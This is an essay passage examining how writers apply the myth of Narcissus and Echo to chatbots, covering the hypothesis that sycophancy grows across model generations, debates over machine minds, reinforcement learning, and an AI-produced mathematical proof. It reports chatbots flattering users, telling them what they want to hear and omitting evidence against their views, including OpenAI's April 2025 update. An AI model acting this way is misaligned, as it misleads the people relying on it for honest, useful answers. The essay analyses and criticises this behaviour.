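*The Narcissus Hypothesis* (Cadei and Internò, 2025) also describes flattery by chatbots but assigns the myth's roles differently. In the paper, the model is Narcissus, its training text is the pool, and people are Echo, repeating the model's words and gradually losing their own voice.

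The idea is that people publish text written with chatbots, developers train new models on it, and people use those models to write more. Chatbot text grows much faster than text from the real world, so each new model learns more from the output of earlier ones. Since training has already pushed that output towards pleasing people, Cadei and Internò expect each generation to flatter a little more than the last, at the expense of truth. A model that learns from models' writing resembles Narcissus looking at his reflection, but Ovid's Narcissus turns everybody away and has no interest in pleasing them.

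To test the hypothesis, Cadei and Internò collected the results of personality questionnaires that other researchers had given to 31 models. The questionnaires measure openness (O), conscientiousness (C), extraversion (E), agreeableness (A) and neuroticism (N), which Cadei and Internò rescale to run from 0 to 1. They count O, C and A as socially desirable and the other two as undesirable, and combine them into one score for "social desirability bias":

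(O + C + A − N − E + 2) / 5

Adding 2 and dividing by 5 keeps the result between 0 and 1. Alibaba's Qwen 1.5-7B-Chat, for example, has O = 0.602, C = 0.900, A = 0.831, N = 0.246 and E = 0.357. The desirable traits add up to 2.333 and the undesirable ones to 0.603, so the score is (2.333 − 0.603 + 2) / 5, or 0.746. Across the 31 models, the score rose by 0.0466 a year.

The trend is clear, but agreeableness accounts for only about a quarter of it. The yearly changes in the five traits, each counted in the direction that raises the score, add up to 0.2328, and dividing by 5 gives the 0.0466. Agreeableness contributes 0.0576 of the 0.2328. Conscientiousness contributes a third and falling neuroticism nearly another quarter, but coming across as careful and calm is not flattery.

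Even the agreeableness score is poor evidence of flattery. In some of the tests, a model rates statements about itself, such as that it loves to help others. A model could truthfully agree, and then help by pointing out the $1,200 missing from the coffee stall's budget. TRAIT, the test behind about half of the scores, is closer to a real conversation, because the model reads about a situation and chooses between answers. In one example, somebody at an emotional play with a reserved acquaintance asks how to handle their own feelings. The gentler answers are considerate towards the acquaintance, but they neither praise the person asking nor agree with a mistake. To measure flattery, a test would have to check whether a model tells users what they want to hear instead of what is true or useful, and an agreeableness score does not measure that.

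The trend does not test the proposed cause either, because Cadei and Internò relate the scores to release dates and never measure how much chatbot-written text went into each model. A lot else changed between 2019 and 2024, including the questionnaires. The earliest models on their list only predicted text, while many of the later ones are chatbots with further training in how to answer people. In their table, the plain version of Meta's Llama 2 scores 53.2 out of 100 for agreeableness, and the chat version that Meta built from it scores 76.2. That gap is as large as four years of the trend, even though the two models share the same original training text. Cadei and Internò acknowledge that undisclosed training details may confound the result, and they call the hypothesis conceptual. The loop they describe may exist, but one would expect these scores to rise even without it.

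### What else the mirror can show

Fernandez (2025), reviewing Vallor's *The AI Mirror*, accepts that chatbots can encourage narcissism. They tend to apologise and give in when a user insists that they are wrong, and they resist people's convictions less than other people do. But he objects that a language model, unlike a vanity mirror, reflects a whole society, so users can learn from it about things far outside their own minds. He compares the worry to the older fear that the internet would confine everyone to opinions they agreed with, and cites research suggesting that people seek out like-minded political news less than many assume.

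He is right about what a model contains. The woman with the coffee stall can ask the same chatbot why coffee stalls usually fail, and will probably get a good list. But sycophancy affects which part of what the model contains she sees. Chandra's truthful flatterer has the evidence against its user's opinion and leaves it out. The sycophantic replies in Cheng's study were significantly less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider their point of view, and a user who never hears the other side may not notice that it is missing.

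Keough's one-paragraph instruction was enough to make the models challenge their users, which partly supports Fernandez. But such an instruction helps only if someone wants to use it. Cheng's participants preferred the chatbot that agreed with them, and OpenAI released its April update partly because the users who tried it had liked it.

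## The view that the mirror image misleads, and where the views part

Vallor and Hart use the story of Narcissus to argue against people who think they have met a mind in a machine. The AI researcher Reuben Cohn-Gordon used it in *GPT's Very Inhuman Mind* (2023) to challenge people who are sure the machine has no mind.

Cohn-Gordon starts by contrasting an ordinary echo with Echo the nymph. An echo in a valley distorts Amharic, Swahili and English in much the same way, because the valley understands none of them. When somebody calls "Where are you?", the nymph understands the question, and in Cohn-Gordon's playful version she returns it as a taunt. Sceptics think ChatGPT is like the valley, and that its users supply the meaning themselves, as a hiker might hear mockery in an echo.

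Cohn-Gordon thinks this suspicion comes from programming. A chess program receives a line of characters, works out where the pieces stand, and applies the rules of chess. Many AI researchers expected a machine that understood language to work similarly, with a built-in grammar and store of facts. Nobody put either into ChatGPT, so its good answers look like a trick to them. But the evidence for the trick keeps changing. When two critics asked GPT-3, an earlier model, what fried eggs eat for breakfast, it answered toast and fruit. ChatGPT answered that eggs eat nothing because they are not alive, and the critics moved on to other failings.

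Cohn-Gordon's own view comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In Ryle's example, a tourist in Oxford sees all the departments and asks where the university is, although the university is nothing more than its departments and colleges. Ryle thought people make the same mistake when they look for intelligence as something separate from intelligent behaviour. So Cohn-Gordon's Narcissus is the sceptic, who searches behind competent answers for "true understanding".

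Casting the sceptic as Narcissus is only half convincing. Ovid's Narcissus does reach through the surface for something that isn't there, but he does so because he believes the boy is real. The narrator, who tells him that what he seeks is nowhere (3.432–435), sounds much more like a sceptic. Ryle's argument is strong against a sceptic who insists that a competent system lacks something but can't say what. It is weaker against Vallor, who says the system lacks experience, because asking whether a chatbot has experience is not obviously like asking where the university is.

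Cohn-Gordon also borrows the term "deepity" from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who uses it for a sentence with one reading that is true but trivial and another that would be astonishing if true but is false. Cohn-Gordon's example is the claim that language models are "mere stochastic parrots", programs that string words together by probability. "AI is a mirror" may be another deepity. Everybody agrees that a model's output depends on what people have written, but it would be far more surprising if the output could never contain anything people had not already thought of.

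### Whether a model returns only what people put in

Vallor comes close to the surprising version. In passages that van Bussel quotes, she wrote in 2024 that AI systems "merely fabricate variations on stories already told" (p. 36) and "can't think their way out of a paper bag" (p. 81). On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that an unreleased model had produced a large set of new mathematical results. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, puts the number at 372, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

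The conjecture concerns puzzles in which, roughly, every point in a network must get one of, say, a hundred colours, and each rule links two points so that the colour of one fixes the colour of the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find: choose a colour for one point, follow the rules from there, and start again with another colour if they clash. But when a few rules have to be broken, according to the conjecture, it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold together from puzzles in which hardly any can. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) calls the conjecture an iconic question and reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish their own milestone when they heard rumours of an AI proof.

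Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, texted her first impressions to her husband, Aaronson, who published them. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", meaning a way of writing information with enough redundancy that a checker can test it by reading only a few places. She suspects that a more natural code might also work, and she found the paper almost unreadable without AI help. Aaronson's post appeared the day after the release, when it seemed that no human had yet understood the argument. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, provided the assurance that it was correct.

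Another of the results answers a question that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007. They asked whether a quantum computer could carry out any operation on its data efficiently if it could consult the right "oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions instantly. The model proved that it could, though most experts had expected the opposite. A system that only repeated prevailing opinion would be unlikely to have reached that result.

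Vallor's defenders can point out that the Unique Games proof draws on a lot of earlier work, as Moshkovitz also noticed. But human proofs do too. If "variations on stories already told" is broad enough to cover this proof, it covers nearly all of mathematics and no longer distinguishes AI from people.

Such results probably come partly from a kind of training that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts with training on human feedback. The developers give a model problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts at each, the program marks them, and the developers adjust the model so that the steps in successful attempts become more likely, then repeat the process with new attempts. Nobody needs to have written the successful solution beforehand or to like it. If the woman with the coffee stall had set her budget as an exercise of this kind,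 the answer "the numbers look solid" would have failed, however pleasant it was to read.

Researchers disagree about how much this training adds. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a small model on 120 problems from the AIME, an American school competition. Training raised the share of correct attempts from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. The researchers then had the untrained version write the solutions, and compared the two versions' top-ranked next token (a word or piece of a word) at every step. Where these differed, they used the trained version's token. They did this at only about 4 percent of positions, but the success rate rose to 18.4 percent, which is 90.5 percent of the full gain from training. Just making the untrained version begin with "Alright", as the trained version habitually did, produced 35 percent of the gain.

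These results suggest that the model already had most of the ability after training on text, and that the later stage mainly taught it when to use that ability. This gives the mirror image some support. But a few words can redirect a whole solution. With the inserted words, the average solution grew to nearly twice its former length, although the version without the later training still wrote 96 percent of it.

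*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues instead that practice on simple steps lets a model build long chains of reasoning that it could not produce before. Suppose, for illustration, that a solution needs twenty steps and the model gets each one right 60 percent of the time. It will get all twenty right about once in 27,000 attempts. If training raises the rate for each step to 95 percent, it will get the whole solution right more than one time in three. Whether the model "already had" a solution it would have found once in 27,000 attempts depends partly on what "already had" means. Neither paper studied the model that proved the Unique Games Conjecture, so the dispute may look different for models that capable.

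Vallor also argues that AI cannot take part in what the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars called the space of reasons, where speakers justify what they say and answer for it (p. 106). In *Shannon Vallor's The AI Mirror*, Hudson replies that justifying what one says sounds like something language models can do. He says that ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, already made people feel heard and understood, and he asks what more the space of reasons could require. This argument is poor because a flatterer gives people the same feeling, and the space of reasons requires a good deal more than that. Moshkovitz's experience supports Hudson better. She asked OpenAI's model Astra exactly what one component of the proof guarantees, and it assembled an answer from claims scattered across the paper.

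The best defence of Vallor concedes the point about mathematics. Lee reads her as worried about moral imagination, the ability to picture ways of living that past data do not contain. In a passage that Stanford Social Innovation Review quotes, she wants people to invent "new and wiser ways of living together". No program can check a proposal for that as Lean checks a proof, so developers have to rely more on human judgement, including the ratings that can reward agreement. This reliance may keep a model's ideas about how to live close to what people already approve of, which is a more specific reason for concern than the age of its data. It makes Vallor's worry plausible, but it does not show that a model could never suggest a new political arrangement worth trying, since people also work from the past.

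### Whether flattery is a reflection at all

A bathroom mirror would show the woman with the coffee stall a smudge on her face, but a sycophantic chatbot leaves out the $1,200 gap in her budget. Vallor has an answer to this, because she holds that mirrors also "magnify, occlude, and distort" (pp. 13–14, quoted in *Shannon Vallor's The AI Mirror*). A sycophantic chatbot could then be compared to a curved funfair mirror that makes everybody look slim, except that the chatbot praises the coffee plan because this particular user is hoping for praise. "Reflection" is an even odder word given the earlier finding that some models became more agreeable even after conversations with no information about the user.

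The mirror image also leaves out the company that shapes the chatbot's behavior. OpenAI added a reward signal in April 2025, got a more flattering chatbot, and started restoring the old version within days. Narcissus's pool, by contrast, has no owner who could change it. A reader who thinks of chatbots through his story will naturally ask what is wrong with the user, and may never ask who decided how the chatbot should behave.

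Vallor does not make that mistake. She told New Humanist that people laboriously make these reflections, and she writes that big technology companies have gone "from intermediaries of social power to its primary executors" (p. 175). Van Bussel still thinks she concentrates on the technical limits of AI and neglects the institutions that exploit them. She proposes moral education for technologists as one remedy. He answers that even conscientious engineers work for companies that put shareholder value first, and he suggests that antitrust action or worker ownership might achieve more.

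The April update supports his view, since OpenAI released it even though some of its own expert testers had doubts. More virtuous testers would not have helped unless they had the power to delay the launch. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the update complicates his view a little, because it shows that a company can also have reasons to make its product less flattering.

Echo may be a better model for a flattering chatbot than the pool. Juno, who had power over her, limited what she could say as a punishment. Echo can also change the meaning of a sentence by repeating only part of it. Suppose the woman asks, "Do you think forty cups a day will cover my costs?" Echo would answer, "Forty cups a day will cover my costs", turning the question into an assurance.

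How far the comparison goes depends on whether Echo means anything by her answers, and classicists disagree about that. Laurel Fulkerson and Tim Stover read her as a woman who speaks in her own voice against the odds, reshaping Narcissus's words out of love and a wish to control him. Cohn-Gordon's taunting nymph belongs to this tradition. The philosopher Adriana Cavarero thinks that Echo returns only sounds, which Narcissus turns back into meaning because he is eager for a conversation. Echo can't choose to stay silent either, and on this reading her only deliberate act is trying to embrace Narcissus. The literary theorist Gayatri Spivak likewise attributes Echo's apt replies to chance.

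Ovid's text gives some support to both sides. Echo can only wait for sounds to send back (3.377–378), much as a chatbot waits for a prompt. But she still pities Narcissus when only her voice is left, so even then she is more than Cohn-Gordon's echo in a valley. If Cavarero is right, Echo resembles the chatbot that sceptics describe, whose users supply all the meaning. If Fulkerson and Stover are right, she resembles a chatbot with aims of its own, or perhaps one whose replies serve the aims of the company behind it. On either reading, she is a poor picture of flattery in one respect, because Narcissus runs away from her, whereas people tend to come back to a chatbot that agrees with them.

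### Whether seeing through the reflection helps

The philosopher Daniel Story thinks critics like Vallor underestimate people's ability to correct themselves. In the early 1920s Arthur Conan Doyle believed that photographs of the Cottingley fairies were real, but two girls in Yorkshire had faked them with paper cut-outs. People have since learned what a photograph can and cannot prove. Story expects them to learn the same about language models, because "we are rarely duped by our creations forever".

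Ford reported in November 2026, two years after Story's review, that many people still find the question of AI consciousness open. That does not refute Story, because informed disagreement is different from being duped by a fairy photograph. But his comparison holds only if the technology stays much the same while people get used to it. A faked photograph from 1917 is as easy to judge as ever, whereas somebody who learned in 2022 to recognise a chatbot by its silly mistakes has had to learn again several times.

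Story also addresses only one mistake, taking a program for an intelligent agent. Correcting it does not protect anyone from flattery. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who knew a reply came from an AI were swayed just as much by it. Ovid's recognition scene fits that result, since Narcissus says *iste ego sum* and then goes back to the face.

In *Digital Narcissus*, the writer Matthew Kerns thinks that today's Narcissus will not even recognize himself. Ovid's Narcissus can tell that the image is his own because the pool is silent, but a chatbot supplies words, often better ones than its user could find. Kerns argues that a user cannot say "I am he" to something more articulate and patient than himself, so the user concludes that he has met someone else. The chatbot "doesn't have to flatter" for this to happen. Kerns thinks the people most at risk are careful thinkers whom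 others have seldom understood, and that they feel something closer to relief than to vanity.

Kerns's use of the recognition scene is the most interesting in the debate, because it starts from what actually makes Narcissus see his mistake. But Kerns is wrong that the love collapses once Narcissus knows whose face it is. In Ovid, it outlasts the discovery and even his death. Kerns also presents his warning as the inverse of Tiresias's prophecy, saying that the new Narcissus will live long provided he never learns what he is looking at. Tiresias said almost exactly the same thing, and the difference is that Kerns expects the condition to be met.

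Kerns's argument has another difficulty. If a chatbot finishes a user's sentences better than the user can, some of what they read is not their own, and they are right to think so. They are wrong only if they take the source for a person who cares about them. Kerns's only evidence is experiences he expects readers to recognise. Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks both came to suspect their chatbots, which is also evidence against the idea that users never see through them.

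### Who is at the pool

Four of the accounts use all three of Ovid's figures. The pool's role in Cohn-Gordon's account is partly a matter of interpretation, because he says more about what his Narcissus is looking for than about the water.

| Author | Narcissus | The pool | Echo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vallor | People who rely on AI to know themselves | AI trained on data about people | A contrast: she repeats one speaker, while a model blends millions |
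| Cohn-Gordon | Sceptics looking for "true understanding" | Intelligent behaviour | Someone who understands, unlike a mere echo |
| Cadei and Internò | A language model | The text it learns from | People who repeat what models write |
| Kerns | A user who feels understood | A chatbot that talks | A reflection that gives itself away |

Cadei and Internò cast a program as Narcissus, while the other authors cast whoever they think is mistaken. Hart casts people who believe machines have minds and Cohn-Gordon casts people who deny it, so two users with opposite opinions of the same chatbot can both be Narcissus. The name therefore adds nothing to the case against either. An author has to decide whether the chatbot has a mind before saying who has been fooled, and the myth provides no basis for that decision.

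People can debate flattery without first settling whether a chatbot has a mind. After its April update, GPT-4o gave people the answers they wanted to hear, and OpenAI could measure and change that behavior either way.
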